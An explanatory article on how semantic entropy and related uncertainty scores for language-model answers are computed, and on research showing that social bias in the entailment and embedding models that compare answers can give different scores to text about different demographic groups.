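# How social bias in entailment and embedding models affects uncertainty scores for text about demographic groups

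## How an uncertainty score is computed from sampled answers

Uncertainty quantification for language models gives each answer a number that estimates how unreliable the answer is. A large language model, such as the kind behind ChatGPT, writes by picking one token (a word or piece of a word) after another from a probability distribution, and its false answers are as fluent as its true ones. Many common scores are based on how much the answers vary when the model is asked the same question, say, ten times, because a model with no firm basis for an answer tends to give several different ones. Computing such a score requires judging which answers mean the same thing, and a second model usually does this. We call the model that answers the question the *answering model* and the separate model that compares its answers the *scoring model*. Scoring models learn from human text, and their output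 can differ between sentences that are identical except for the group of people they mention. As a result, two answers that are equally likely to be correct can get different uncertainty scores.

### What a score triggers

Developers compute these scores to act on them. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues) describes the basic arrangement, in which the system abstains when uncertainty is too high and the question can go to a human operator. The paper describes this as crucial in fields like healthcare, where mistakes have serious consequences. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), the *Nature* paper behind the best-known of these scores, lists milder responses too. The system can warn the user that the answer is unreliable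 or look the matter up before answering. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey by Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), adds asking the user for clarification and using more computation for reasoning.

A system can also use the score to choose which model answers. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, tested a set-up at Cisco in which a high score sends the question from a small, cheap model to a larger one. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) recommends the same kind of score as a safety gate in clinical workflows, but does not report on its use in a working hospital. In all these uses, someone has to pick a threshold, and the system withholds, flags or reroutes answers that score above it.

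### Entailment models and embedding models

An entailment model is a classifier that takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs a probability for each of three labels. In practice, the meaning of the labels comes from how people wrote the training data. For the MultiNLI corpus (MNLI), described in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), crowdworkers read a sentence and wrote three new ones. One had to be true or appropriate whenever the original was true (entailment), one had to be false or inappropriate whenever the original was true (contradiction), and one had to meet neither condition (neutral). The older SNLI corpus, from *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), uses the same three labels. In one SNLI example, a caption about a soccer game with several male players entails "Some men are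 playing a sport". The task is called natural language inference, so entailment models are most often called "NLI models" in the literature.

Entailment can hold in only one direction. "Rosa adopted a poodle" entails "Rosa adopted a dog", but the reverse pair is neutral because the dog might have been a terrier. Roughly, two sentences mean the same thing when each entails the other.

An embedding model works differently. It reads one text at a time and turns it into a vector, a list of several hundred or a thousand numbers, and its training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

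cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If every vector has length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so grouping by distance uses the same information as grouping by cosine similarity. Because similarity is a matter of degree, someone has to choose a cut-off to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

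### Semantic entropy, step by step

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when everything falls into one category and largest when spread evenly over many. *Semantic entropy* is the entropy of a set of sampled answers, computed after grouping together the answers that share a meaning. Without the grouping, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" would count as three different answers even though they mean the same thing.

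Farquhar and colleagues first draw ten answers to the same question from the same model at a sampling temperature of 1, changing only the random seed. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. They also draw one answer at a low temperature of 0.1, which they treat as the model's best attempt and mark as right or wrong.

The program then compares the answers. It puts the question in front of each one, since the word "Paris" alone entails little, and runs the entailment model on a pair of answers in both directions. In the version by Pishehvar and colleagues, two answers share a meaning only if the probability of entailment exceeds 0.5 both ways. Requiring entailment in both directions is sometimes too strict. A model in the *Nature* study was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "in 1998" once and "on 1 October 1998"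 twice. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method treated the two answers as having different meanings and flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

The program then groups the answers. Testing every pair of ten answers would take 90 runs of the entailment model, two for each of the 45 pairs. Farquhar and colleagues instead take the answers one at a time, compare each with the first member of every existing group, and start a new group if none matches. This shortcut assumes that sameness of meaning is transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C). True synonymy is transitive, but a trained classifier's judgments may not be, so the order of the answers can sometimes change the groups.

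The last step is arithmetic. Write p(c) for the share of the answers that fall in group c. The score is

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where the sum runs over the groups. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the ten answers are seven versions of Canberra, two of Sydney and one of Melbourne. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With natural logarithms the three terms come to 0.250, 0.322 and 0.230, and H is about 0.80 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy that goes with the natural logarithm). Pishehvar and colleagues divide by log k, where k is the number of samples, to get a figure between 0 and 1. Here that is 0.80 / 2.30, or about 0.35. The single Melbourne answer adds nearly as much to the total as the seven Canberra answers do.

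This is the "discrete" form of semantic entropy, which needs only the text of the answers. The standard form weights each answer by the probability the answering model assigned to its tokens, adjusted for length, and adds up those weights within each group. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well. One weakness of counting so few samples is that ten draws will usually miss a meaning that turns up one time in fifty. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) proposes a correction that estimates how many meanings the sample missed.

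Sampling several answers and comparing them takes roughly ten times the computation of a plain answer, according to *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post accompanying the *Nature* paper. The post is by OATML, the Oxford group that developed the method.

### Other scores from the same samples

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) describes semantic entropy and the many methods related to it as combinations of an operator and an aggregator. The operator is the scoring model that compares two answers, and the aggregator combines all the comparisons into one number. Most research has developed new aggregators while using existing models as the operator.

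The simplest aggregator counts the groups. Another subtracts the average similarity over all pairs of answers from 1. A third, the sum of eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, treats the answers as points in a network with links weighted by similarity. This score is a smooth version of the group count that needs no yes-or-no decisions, and it equals the count if similarity is exactly 1 within groups and 0 across them. The table applies three of these scores to ten answers under that idealised assumption.

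| Sizes of the groups | Number of groups | Semantic entropy (nats) | 1 − average pairwise similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 3 | 1.09 | 0.73 |
| ten groups of 1 | 10 | 2.30 | 1 |

In practice, the choice of method matters more than the methods' similarity suggests. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, took the 10% of questions in a benchmark that each method rated most uncertain and measured the overlap between lists, meaning the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap between semantic entropy and the eigenvalue score was 0.134, so the two methods would mostly flag different questions.

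Embedding models can replace the entailment model altogether. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses a simple cut-off. It encodes each answer with LaBSE, a multilingual embedding model, and groups answers whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.75, a value the researchers chose after native speakers had checked examples. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, November 2026) uses a more elaborate method. It encodes each answer together with its question, using the embedding model SimCSE, and clusters the vectors with K-medoids, an algorithm that represents each cluster by one actual answer. The program tries different numbers of clusters, rejects any division that leaves a cluster too loose, and selects for clusters that are tight and far apart. The entropy calculation is then much the same as before.

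Raveendran and colleagues report results competitive with entailment-based grouping on five question-answering datasets, and anyone can inspect the clusters. But they tuned the looseness limit separately for each model and dataset, which requires answers already marked right or wrong. The search also starts at two clusters unless the vectors are nearly identical, so ten differently worded versions of one correct answer would apparently still get a score above zero.

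SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits one main response into sentences and checks each against further samples from the same model, without grouping the samples. In its entailment version, a sample serves as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis, and the sentence's score is the probability of contradiction averaged over the samples. Chen and colleagues still counted SelfCheckGPT among the mainstream methods in 2026. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a newer framework in the same family, includes a module that estimates how common each word is across the samples and pools words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9.

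Finally, a general-purpose language model can judge entailment. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two candidate answers and asked whether the first answer entails the second, allowing entailment, contradiction or neutral as replies. After comparing it with a dedicated entailment model, they chose GPT-3.5 because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters. Its judgments still depend on whatever patterns it learned from its training data.

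Some uncertainty scores need no scoring model. A developer can read the answering model's token probabilities or ask the model whether its own answer is true. These scores can still have gaps between demographic groups, but biased comparisons between answers cannot cause those gaps.

### How researchers grade a score

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. It is 1 if every correct answer has a lower score than every incorrect one, and 0.5 on average if the scores are random.

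Answers are well calibrated when their stated confidence matches the share that are correct, so about 80% of answers given with 80% confidence should be right. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.81 for a wrong answer and 0.01 for a right one, so a lower score is better.

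Calibration and the Brier score apply to confidences, so an entropy of 0.80 nats must first be converted to one. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues describe a simple method that sorts answers of known quality into bins by uncertainty, then uses each bin's average quality as the confidence for new answers that fall in it. AUROC needs no conversion because it depends only on the order of the scores. A score can therefore rank answers well and still give badly wrong confidences. According to *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, earlier work focused on ranking and neglected calibration.

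Farquhar and colleagues measured ranking by AUROC and report an average of 0.790 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of task and model, against 0.691 for entropy over the raw wording. In 2026, Hoche and colleagues got only 0.610 for semantic entropy over 18 combinations, half of which used questions about images. The two averages do not contradict each other, because the models and datasets differ. When Hoche and colleagues kept the entropy calculation and changed only the scoring model, to an encoder they had trained to recognise matching answers, the average rose to 0.726. Across all the methods they tried, the change helped in 120 of 126 comparisons. Earlier work had found that switching between off-the-shelf scoring models makes little difference. Hoche and colleagues argue that none of those models suited the job, and their results are consistent with this.

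### Errors that the model repeats

Semantic entropy measures disagreement between answers, so if the answering model gives the same wrong answer ten times, there is one group and H is exactly zero. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect errors that change with the random seed, which they call confabulations. They exclude mistakes the model has learned and reproduces reliably.

Those mistakes are common. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that all ten samples were identical for about 12% of the false answers LLaMA3-8B-Instruct gave on a reading-comprehension dataset. *Semantic Energy* (2025) finds that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers are wrong. On questions built around popular misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy, not far above chance.

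Training models to follow instructions may make this worse. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, collected errors that instruction-tuned models had made with an average token probability of 0.95 or more, and sampled each question ten more times. The same invented answer came back in 68.4% of cases. They also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy falls from 0.78 on base models (before this tuning) to 0.51 on tuned ones. That drop is hard to generalize, because the AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 in the main *Nature* experiments, which also used instruction-tuned models. The 0.51 probably reflects a focus on high-confidence errors, since selecting for high confidence also largely selects for samples that agree.

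One remedy is to compare answers from different models. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* finds that when a single model's samples all agree, different models still disagree more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Without a check like this, a false claim about a demographic group that the answering model repeats in every sample will get a low uncertainty score, even if the scoring model is unbiased.

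### Scoring models in current use

The standard entailment model, microsoft/deberta-large-mnli, is old for this field. It is the large version of DeBERTa, a language encoder from 2020, further trained on MNLI. Pishehvar and colleagues used it in October 2026. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues used it that November in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, which compares each answer with one representative of each group of answers, in both directions. Cho and colleagues used a successor, DeBERTa-v3-large. The embedding models vary more and include LaBSE and SimCSE.

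Microsoft lists DeBERTa-large's accuracy on MNLI test pairs as 91.3% for the kinds of text it was trained on and 91.1% for other kinds, so it gets about one pair in eleven wrong even on its training task. Sampled answers are a different kind of text. Hoche and colleagues built sets of 1,000 answer pairs to test off-the-shelf scoring models. For pairs such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence with the same content, entailment models gave an average similarity of 0.29, where a perfect comparison would give 1. An embedding model made the opposite error, giving an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to pairs in which one answer was correct and the other differed only in the key fact.

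### Ordinary error and social bias

These mistakes don't depend on whom the text is about. They raise the entropy when they split one meaning into two groups and lower it when they merge two meanings into one. If an entailment model separates short answers from long ones equally often whether the question concerns a Norwegian or a Nigerian, all the scores rise together, and a developer who sets the threshold by looking at real scores will largely correct for this.

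A scoring model has a *social bias* when its score for whether two texts agree shifts systematically with the demographic group they mention, even though the correct score stays the same. The texts can indicate the group with a word such as "woman" or "Muslim", or with only a first name. The natural test is a counterfactual swap, which changes only that word or name. Let s(a, b) be the model's similarity score for a pair of answers, and let a′ and b′ be the same answers after the swap. For a single pair, s(a, b) and s(a′, b′) will nearly always differ a little, because these models are sensitive to any change of wording. The bias is the average of s(a, b) − s(a′, b′) over many pairs. Researchers have measured such effects in both entailment and embedding models. No single threshold compensates for them, because a threshold that suits one group's scores is too strict or too lax for the other's.

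The main harm is a *group gap*, which is a difference in uncertainty scores between content about different groups that is equally likely to be correct. Social bias in the scoring model can cause a group gap, but so can ordinary error. Suppose the answering model gives answers of uneven length about one group, some curt and some padded with qualifications, and answers of similar length about another. An entailment model that makes more errors when answers differ in length would then split the first group's answers more often, even if it didn't react to any group word. Swapping the group words in the finished answers doesn't change their length, so this counterfactual test would show no bias in the scoring model even though the gap in scores remained.

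## Social bias in entailment models

### Stereotypes in the training sentences

The crowdworkers who wrote the training sentences for entailment models had to invent much of the content. For SNLI, they saw only a photo's caption, not the photo, and with so little information, some relied on stereotypes. In *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017) searched the corpus's roughly 570,000 pairs for these stereotypes. In one pair, the caption describes Muslim worshippers marching towards Mecca, and the worker's neutral sentence is "The Muslims are terrorists".

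To find patterns as well as single offensive sentences, Rudinger and colleagues computed pointwise mutual information,

PMI(w₁, w₂) = log [ P(w₁, w₂) / (P(w₁) P(w₂)) ],

where w₁ is a word in the caption and w₂ a word in the sentence written in response. PMI is 0 if the two words occur together as often as chance predicts and positive if they occur together more often. "Gossip" and "husbands" were among the words most strongly tied to captions about women, and "shrimp" and "rice" among those tied to "Asian man". The clearest patterns concerned gender. The researchers warn against concluding that other stereotypes are absent, since gender is easier to see in a photo than religion is, and the corpus has few sentences about some groups.

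Training on these pairs does not necessarily make a model biased. The gender stereotypes looked strongest under the neutral label, probably because workers were told to write something that "might be true", which encouraged them to guess. A model that learns to answer "neutral" when a caption mentions women and the response mentions gossip has learned the correct label. The contradiction pairs could do more harm, because workers often made a caption false just by replacing the race or nationality in it with another one. A model could learn from this that any two such words contradict each other, but a person can be both Asian and American. Word counts don't show what a model learns, so later researchers tested trained models.

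### Two million pairs that should all be neutral

*On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced the test that much of the later work starts from. Both sentences in a pair have the form "The [subject] [verb] a/an [object]". They differ only in the subject, which is an occupation in the premise and a gendered word in the hypothesis, as in "The accountant ate a bagel" and "The woman ate a bagel". The right label is always neutral, because the premise gives no information about the person's gender. The researchers generated over two million pairs from 164 occupations, 27 verbs, 184 objects and three pairs of gendered words.

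In one example of such an error, a model put the probability that "The driver owns a cabinet" entails "The man owns a cabinet" at 0.497. With "woman" in place of "man", the probability of entailment fell to 0.040 and that of contradiction rose to 0.654.

The researchers used three measures of how far a model's predictions are from neutral. Let eᵢ, nᵢ and cᵢ be the probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction for pair i, and let M be the number of pairs. Let 1[…] equal 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

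- Net neutral is the average probability of the neutral label: NN = (1/M) Σ nᵢ.
- Fraction neutral is the share of pairs for which neutral is the most probable label: FN = (1/M) Σ 1[nᵢ = max(eᵢ, nᵢ, cᵢ)].
- The threshold measure is the share of pairs for which the probability of neutral exceeds a cut-off τ: T:τ = (1/M) Σ 1[nᵢ > τ].

A perfect model scores 1 on all of these measures. Dev and colleagues tested three entailment models trained on SNLI. One uses GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector, and the other two use ELMo and BERT, which compute a vector for each word that depends on the rest of the sentence.

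| Test | Word representation | NN | FN | T:0.5 | T:0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation and gender | GloVe | 0.387 | 0.394 | 0.324 | 0.114 |
| Occupation and gender | ELMo | 0.417 | 0.391 | 0.303 | 0.063 |
| Occupation and gender | BERT | 0.421 | 0.397 | 0.374 | 0.209 |
| Adjective and nationality | GloVe | 0.713 | 0.760 | 0.776 | 0.654 |
| Adjective and nationality | ELMo | 0.698 | 0.776 | 0.757 | 0.597 |
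| Adjective and religion | GloVe | 0.710 | 0.765 | 0.785 | 0.636 |
| Adjective and religion | ELMo | 0.635 | 0.651 | 0.700 | 0.524 |

On the gender test all three models chose neutral for about 40% of the pairs, when random guessing would give 33%.

The nationality and religion tests pair a loaded adjective with a group, as in "The evil person crashed a car" and "The French person crashed a car". With 26 adjectives, 32 nationalities and 17 religious groups, there were 2.13 million nationality pairs and 1.13 million religion pairs. The models labeled about a quarter of the pairs as something other than neutral, though ELMo did so for 35% of the religion pairs. Some errors were extreme. For one verb and object, the GloVe model gave a 0.97 probability that a sentence about a "dishonest person" entails the same sentence about a "Muslim person". Across all the sentences that paired "rude" with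 "Iraqi", the model's average probability of entailment was above 0.99. The researchers did not run BERT on these tests because it splits words such as "Kosovar" into pieces, which interfered with the bias-removal method they also wanted to try.

The nationality and religion figures contain an error. If the probability of neutral is above 0.5, neutral must be the most probable label, so FN cannot be smaller than T:0.5. FN is smaller in three of the four rows, by up to five percentage points. The error is too small to remove the effect, but it makes the "quarter" approximate.

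A bigger problem is telling bias from ordinary error. Dev and colleagues argue that ordinary error can't explain the results, because the same models get nearly 90% of SNLI's test pairs right. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because SNLI's test pairs closely resemble its training pairs, whereas one of the templates behind the most extreme errors produces sentences like "The mechanic can afford a pig". As a control, the researchers also removed a random direction from the word vectors, and they report that this had little effect. That was true for GloVe, but when they removed the random direction during BERT's training as well, the share of neutral labels fell from 39.7% to 29.6%. BERT's score therefore depends partly on details of training that are unrelated to gender.

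GloVe dates from 2014 and ELMo from 2018, and recent uncertainty research uses neither as a scoring model. BERT, also from 2018, is more relevant because DeBERTa is a later model of the same kind.

### Separating biased errors from plain ones

A model that labelled every pair a contradiction would score zero on all of these measures, yet it would treat men and women identically. *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) deals with this by multiplying a measure of how neutral the labels are by a measure of whether they stay the same when the gender changes, so a model has to do well on both to score well.

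Sharma, Dey and Sinha (2021), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Natural Language Inference*, directly measured the effect of changing the gender. They took short premises that mention one of 38 occupations but no gender, such as "A nurse is sitting on a bench in the park." They paired each premise with two hypotheses, "This text talks about a female occupation" and the same sentence with "male". They left out premises containing names because the models reacted to names too. They tested three pretrained language models, BERT, RoBERTa and BART, each trained once on SNLI and once on MNLI.

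After training on SNLI, the probability of entailment differed between the two hypotheses by an average of 43 percentage points for BERT, 35 for BART and 27 for RoBERTa. After training on MNLI, which is also what the usual scoring models were trained on, the average differences fell to 24, 16 and 22 points. But RoBERTa gave both hypotheses the same label less often after MNLI training (64% of cases) than after SNLI training (72%).

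The bias also ran mostly towards "male". For male-dominated occupations, the MNLI-trained models gave "male" the higher probability in 90% to 95% of cases. For female-dominated occupations, they gave "female" the higher probability in only 30% to 40%. This looks more like a general bias towards the male hypothesis than a set of detailed stereotypes about jobs.

The sizes of these gaps are hard to interpret because Sharma and colleagues discarded the neutral label and rescaled the other two probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the female hypothesis probabilities of 0.98 for neutral, 0.015 for entailment and 0.005 for contradiction, and gives the male hypothesis 0.98, 0.005 and 0.015. The model correctly assigns almost all the probability to neutral for both pairs. Rescaling changes the entailment probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, which widens the gap between them from 1 percentage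 point to 50.

Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki (2023), in *Evaluating Gender Bias of Pre-trained Language Models in Natural Language Inference*, kept all three labels. Their method, NLI-CoAL, sorts pairs by what a stereotype would predict. If the premise is "The nurse is playing tennis", a biased model should label "The woman is playing tennis" as entailment and "The man is playing tennis" as contradiction. The opposite errors are still errors, but they are no evidence of the stereotype. For occupations without a clear stereotype, the method counts any label other than neutral as biased. The score is

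s = (eₚ + cₐ + (1 − nₙ)) / 3,

where eₚ is the share of entailment labels when the gendered word fits the stereotype, cₐ is the share of contradiction labels when it goes against the stereotype, and nₙ is the share of neutral labels for the remaining occupations.

To check their score, the researchers trained models on data with wrong labels and varied how many of those labels were stereotyped. The score rose with the stereotyped share, with a correlation of 0.999 for English, but a score that counted only neutral labels did not (−0.26). The researchers acknowledge that this check used few occupations and sentence patterns, so the near-perfect result is weaker evidence than it seems.

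The formula doesn't fully separate bias from error either. A model that labels everything a contradiction would get (0 + 1 + 1) / 3, or 0.67, which is higher than BERT-base's score of 0.62. A Chinese RoBERTa model came close to this, labelling more than 90% of every type of pair as contradiction and scoring 0.63. The share of pairs given each label is more informative than the score. Each occupation appears with both genders, so the table below in effect shows how the labels change when the gendered word in the hypothesis is swapped.

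| Model | Entailment, gender fits stereotype | Entailment, gender goes against it | Contradiction, gender fits stereotype | Contradiction, gender goes against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 82.1% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 50.1% |
| BERT-large | 63.5% | 1.3% | 3.7% | 75.2% |
| RoBERTa-base | 48.3% | 3.4% | 1.6% | 57.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | 91.0% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 43.0% |
| Chinese RoBERTa-large | 0.8% | 0.2% | 94.3% | 96.8% |

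Ordinary error can't produce differences like these in the English models. The sentences also come from real image captions, so the criticism that Dev and colleagues' templates were too strange doesn't apply to them. BERT-base chose neutral for about 40% of all pairs in both studies.

Deciding whether two answers mean the same thing requires a stricter standard than the one used in entailment datasets, where a hypothesis need only be likely. Most nurses are women, so a model that infers "woman" from "nurse" is arguably applying the datasets' standard correctly. Sharma and colleagues found that the models' bias across occupations roughly follows US employment statistics. But an answer about a nurse and an answer about a woman still make different claims, so they should not be treated as equivalent.

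### Evidence that points the other way

Luo and Glass (2023) conclude in *Logic Against Bias* that entailment training reduces bias. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on MNLI and compared them with the same encoders before this training and with SimCSE embedding models. One test measures how evenly a model links 65 professions to male and female terms. The fairness score is 100 if the model shows no overall preference for either gender and 0 if it always links professions to the same one. The RoBERTa entailment model scored 88 using its entailment probabilities. The two SimCSE versions of RoBERTa scored 56 and 43.

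This result is compatible with the earlier ones, because entailment models can be less biased than embedding models and still be biased. The comparison with encoders without entailment training is also more mixed than the conclusion suggests. BERT's fairness on professions, measured by probabilities, fell from 91 to 69 after entailment training. On StereoSet, a benchmark where a model chooses between a stereotyped sentence, its opposite and an unrelated one, plain DeBERTa was almost perfectly fair when filling a gap within one sentence, but its score fell from 99.7 to 89.2 after training. The trained models score higher on the paper's headline measure because it multiplies fairness by language understanding, and the plain encoders were poor at language understanding. Plain BERT, for instance, recognised the gender of words such as "aunt" only 64% of the time.

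Much of the fairness that Luo and Glass report comes from using the models' labels instead of their probabilities. On professions, the DeBERTa entailment model scored 81 with probabilities and 98 with labels. A slight lean towards one gender changes the probabilities, but it doesn't change the labels if neutral remains the most probable label for both options. Uncertainty scores that apply a cut-off to each comparison may therefore hide small biases that affect scores computed directly from the probabilities.

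Felkner, Lim and May (2025), in *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability*, question whether entailment tests measure bias reliably. They built 38,144 sentence triples from stereotypes that LGBTQ+ people had reported in a survey. One triple pairs the premises "James is queer" and "James is heterosexual" with the hypothesis "James is a danger to children". They trained 17 language models on MNLI and calculated a bias score from the resulting probabilities in eleven ways.

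The eleven scores often differed on which models were more biased. Of the 55 possible pairs of scores, only ten had an R² of 0.5 or more, meaning one score accounted for at least half the variation in the other. None correlated well with the more common kind of bias test, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the words of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences; the highest R² was 0.14. Incidental wording also affected the scores, including whether a premise used "cis" or "cisgender".

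Some of this disagreement is expected, because the scores measure different things. One counts how often a model labels a stereotype as entailed, and another records which group gets the higher probability, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Felkner and colleagues also wanted a general test for choosing between language models, and for that purpose an entailment test only approximates harm in some other application. This is a smaller problem in uncertainty scoring, where the entailment model is part of the system. Sensitivity to wording remains a problem, because a bias figure from one set of sentences may not hold for another.

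Their results also show a difference between older and newer models. The table gives three of the measurements for four models. The last column counts the triples in which the model labels the stereotype as entailed for the LGBTQ+ premise but as neutral or contradicted for the other premise.

| Model | Entailment probability above 0.5 for the LGBTQ+ premise | Entailment more probable for the LGBTQ+ premise than for the other | Entailed for the LGBTQ+ premise only |
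|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (uncased) | 16.0% | 62.5% | 14.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 11.3% | 72.6% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3% | 67.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.1% | 57.4% | 2.0% |

The newer models label far fewer stereotypes as entailed, but they still tend to give the LGBTQ+ premise the higher probability. As with Luo and Glass's DeBERTa model, the bias is easier to see in the probabilities than in the labels. The last column may overstate how one-sided the bias is, because the paper doesn't report how many triples have only the majority group's premise entailing the stereotype.

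### How far the old numbers carry over

None of these studies tested microsoft/deberta-large-mnli, the standard scoring model. Luo and Glass trained their own DeBERTa model in an unusual format, to classify whether the statement "h is entailed by p" is true, where h and p are the two sentences. Their model got 83.4% of MNLI's mismatched test pairs right, while Microsoft reports 91.1% for its own, so the two may well differ in bias too.

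Checks of how DeBERTa models group answers have so far looked at overall accuracy. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* reports 94% accuracy in an audit of DeBERTa-v2-XXLarge, a larger model in the family. Claude 4.5 judged the groupings, and the researchers reviewed its judgments by hand. Most errors were false splits, where the model separated wordy refusals that all meant "I don't know". The audit did not compare demographic groups, so the 6% overall error rate could be 4% for text about one group and 12% for text about another.

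The older results show no trend from which to estimate the missing figure. Anantaprayoon and colleagues tested models trained on SNLI and found that RoBERTa-base chose neutral for 59% of pairs, while the larger RoBERTa model did so for only 40%, about the same as BERT-base. Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that training on MNLI produces smaller gender gaps, and Felkner and colleagues' suggest that newer language models label fewer stereotypes as entailed. The direction of the bias that Dev and colleagues found is therefore a better guide to current models than its size.

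The tests by Dev and colleagues also differ from the task of a scoring model. In their sentence pairs about gender, nationality and religion, the right label is always neutral, so a model can fail only by finding a relation that isn't there. When ten sampled answers agree, the right label is entailment, and the main concern is that the model will miss it. A model could pass every test and still miss more entailments in text about one group than in text about another.

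Semantic entropy merges two answers only if each entails the other, so a model that wrongly infers "woman" from "nurse" would also have to infer "nurse" from "woman" to merge them by mistake. The gender tests ran only from occupation to gender, so they don't show whether models make the reverse inference. SelfCheckGPT is more exposed to bias because it checks only one direction, and a stereotyped contradiction directly affects its score.

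Most of this research also concerns gender and jobs. *On Measuring Social Biases in Prompt-Based Multi-Task Learning* (2022) covers a wider range of groups. It introduced BBNLI, a set of entailment pairs with hand-written hypotheses on 16 harmful stereotypes. The paper used BBNLI to test T0, a language model that performs entailment from written instructions, but the set would work equally well on a DeBERTa model.

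### Dialect

Grammar and spelling can also mark text as belonging to a group. In *VALUE*, Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested entailment on African American Vernacular English, which they estimate nearly 33 million people speak. They wrote rules that turn standard American English into the dialect without changing its meaning, such as turning "He doesn't have a camera" into "He don't have no camera". Speakers of the dialect in Atlanta checked a sample of the results, and a majority accepted between 91% and 98% of the changes for each type of rule they judged.

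The overall effect on accuracy was small. A RoBERTa-base model trained on ordinary MNLI got 83.6% of standard pairs right and 82.8% of the converted ones. It got 82.1% on a smaller set that speakers had approved or rewritten, but that set contains a different selection of pairs, so the last figure isn't strictly comparable.

A small net drop in accuracy can hide many new errors, because other labels go from wrong to right. Ziems and colleagues therefore took pairs that the model had labelled correctly, introduced one dialect feature into the hypothesis, and counted how often the label became wrong. They also broke the new errors down by type. One type is the missed entailment, where the correct label is entailment but the model no longer predicts it. Such errors would cause two answers with the same meaning to be treated as different.

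| Dialect feature | Correct labels that became wrong | Of all pairs, missed entailments | Pairs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double negatives ("don't have no") | 6.9% | 3.4% | 625 |
| Vocabulary and spelling | 5.9% | 3.1% | 4,902 |
| Dropped "who" or "that" | 5.9% | 3.1% | 324 |
| Dropped auxiliaries ("We better than before") | 4.2% | 1.4% | 1,477 |
| "Been" and "done" | 3.1% | 1.1% | 457 |
| Uninflected verbs ("She study") | 2.9% | 1.3% | 1,526 |

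The highest rate in the study, 9.1% for sentences that open with a negative such as "Won't nothing", comes from one error in eleven pairs. The table reports missed entailments as a share of all pairs, including those where entailment was never the right label, so the rate among true entailments is higher. But any unfamiliar rewording will change some labels, and the study has no control that rewords the sentences within standard English, so part of each figure may reflect rewording in general rather than dialect.

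Language models mostly answer in standard English unless a user asks for something else, so dialect is more likely to reach the scoring model through the question. Semantic entropy compares answers with the question attached. If the question is in African American English, both texts in every comparison therefore begin with the same dialect passage. Ziems and colleagues' feature-by-feature test doesn't cover this case, since it changed only the hypothesis. A shared dialect passage may be easier for the model than a mismatch between the two texts, but that needs testing. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) extended the conversion rules to 50 varieties of English, so the tools exist to test this for more than one dialect.

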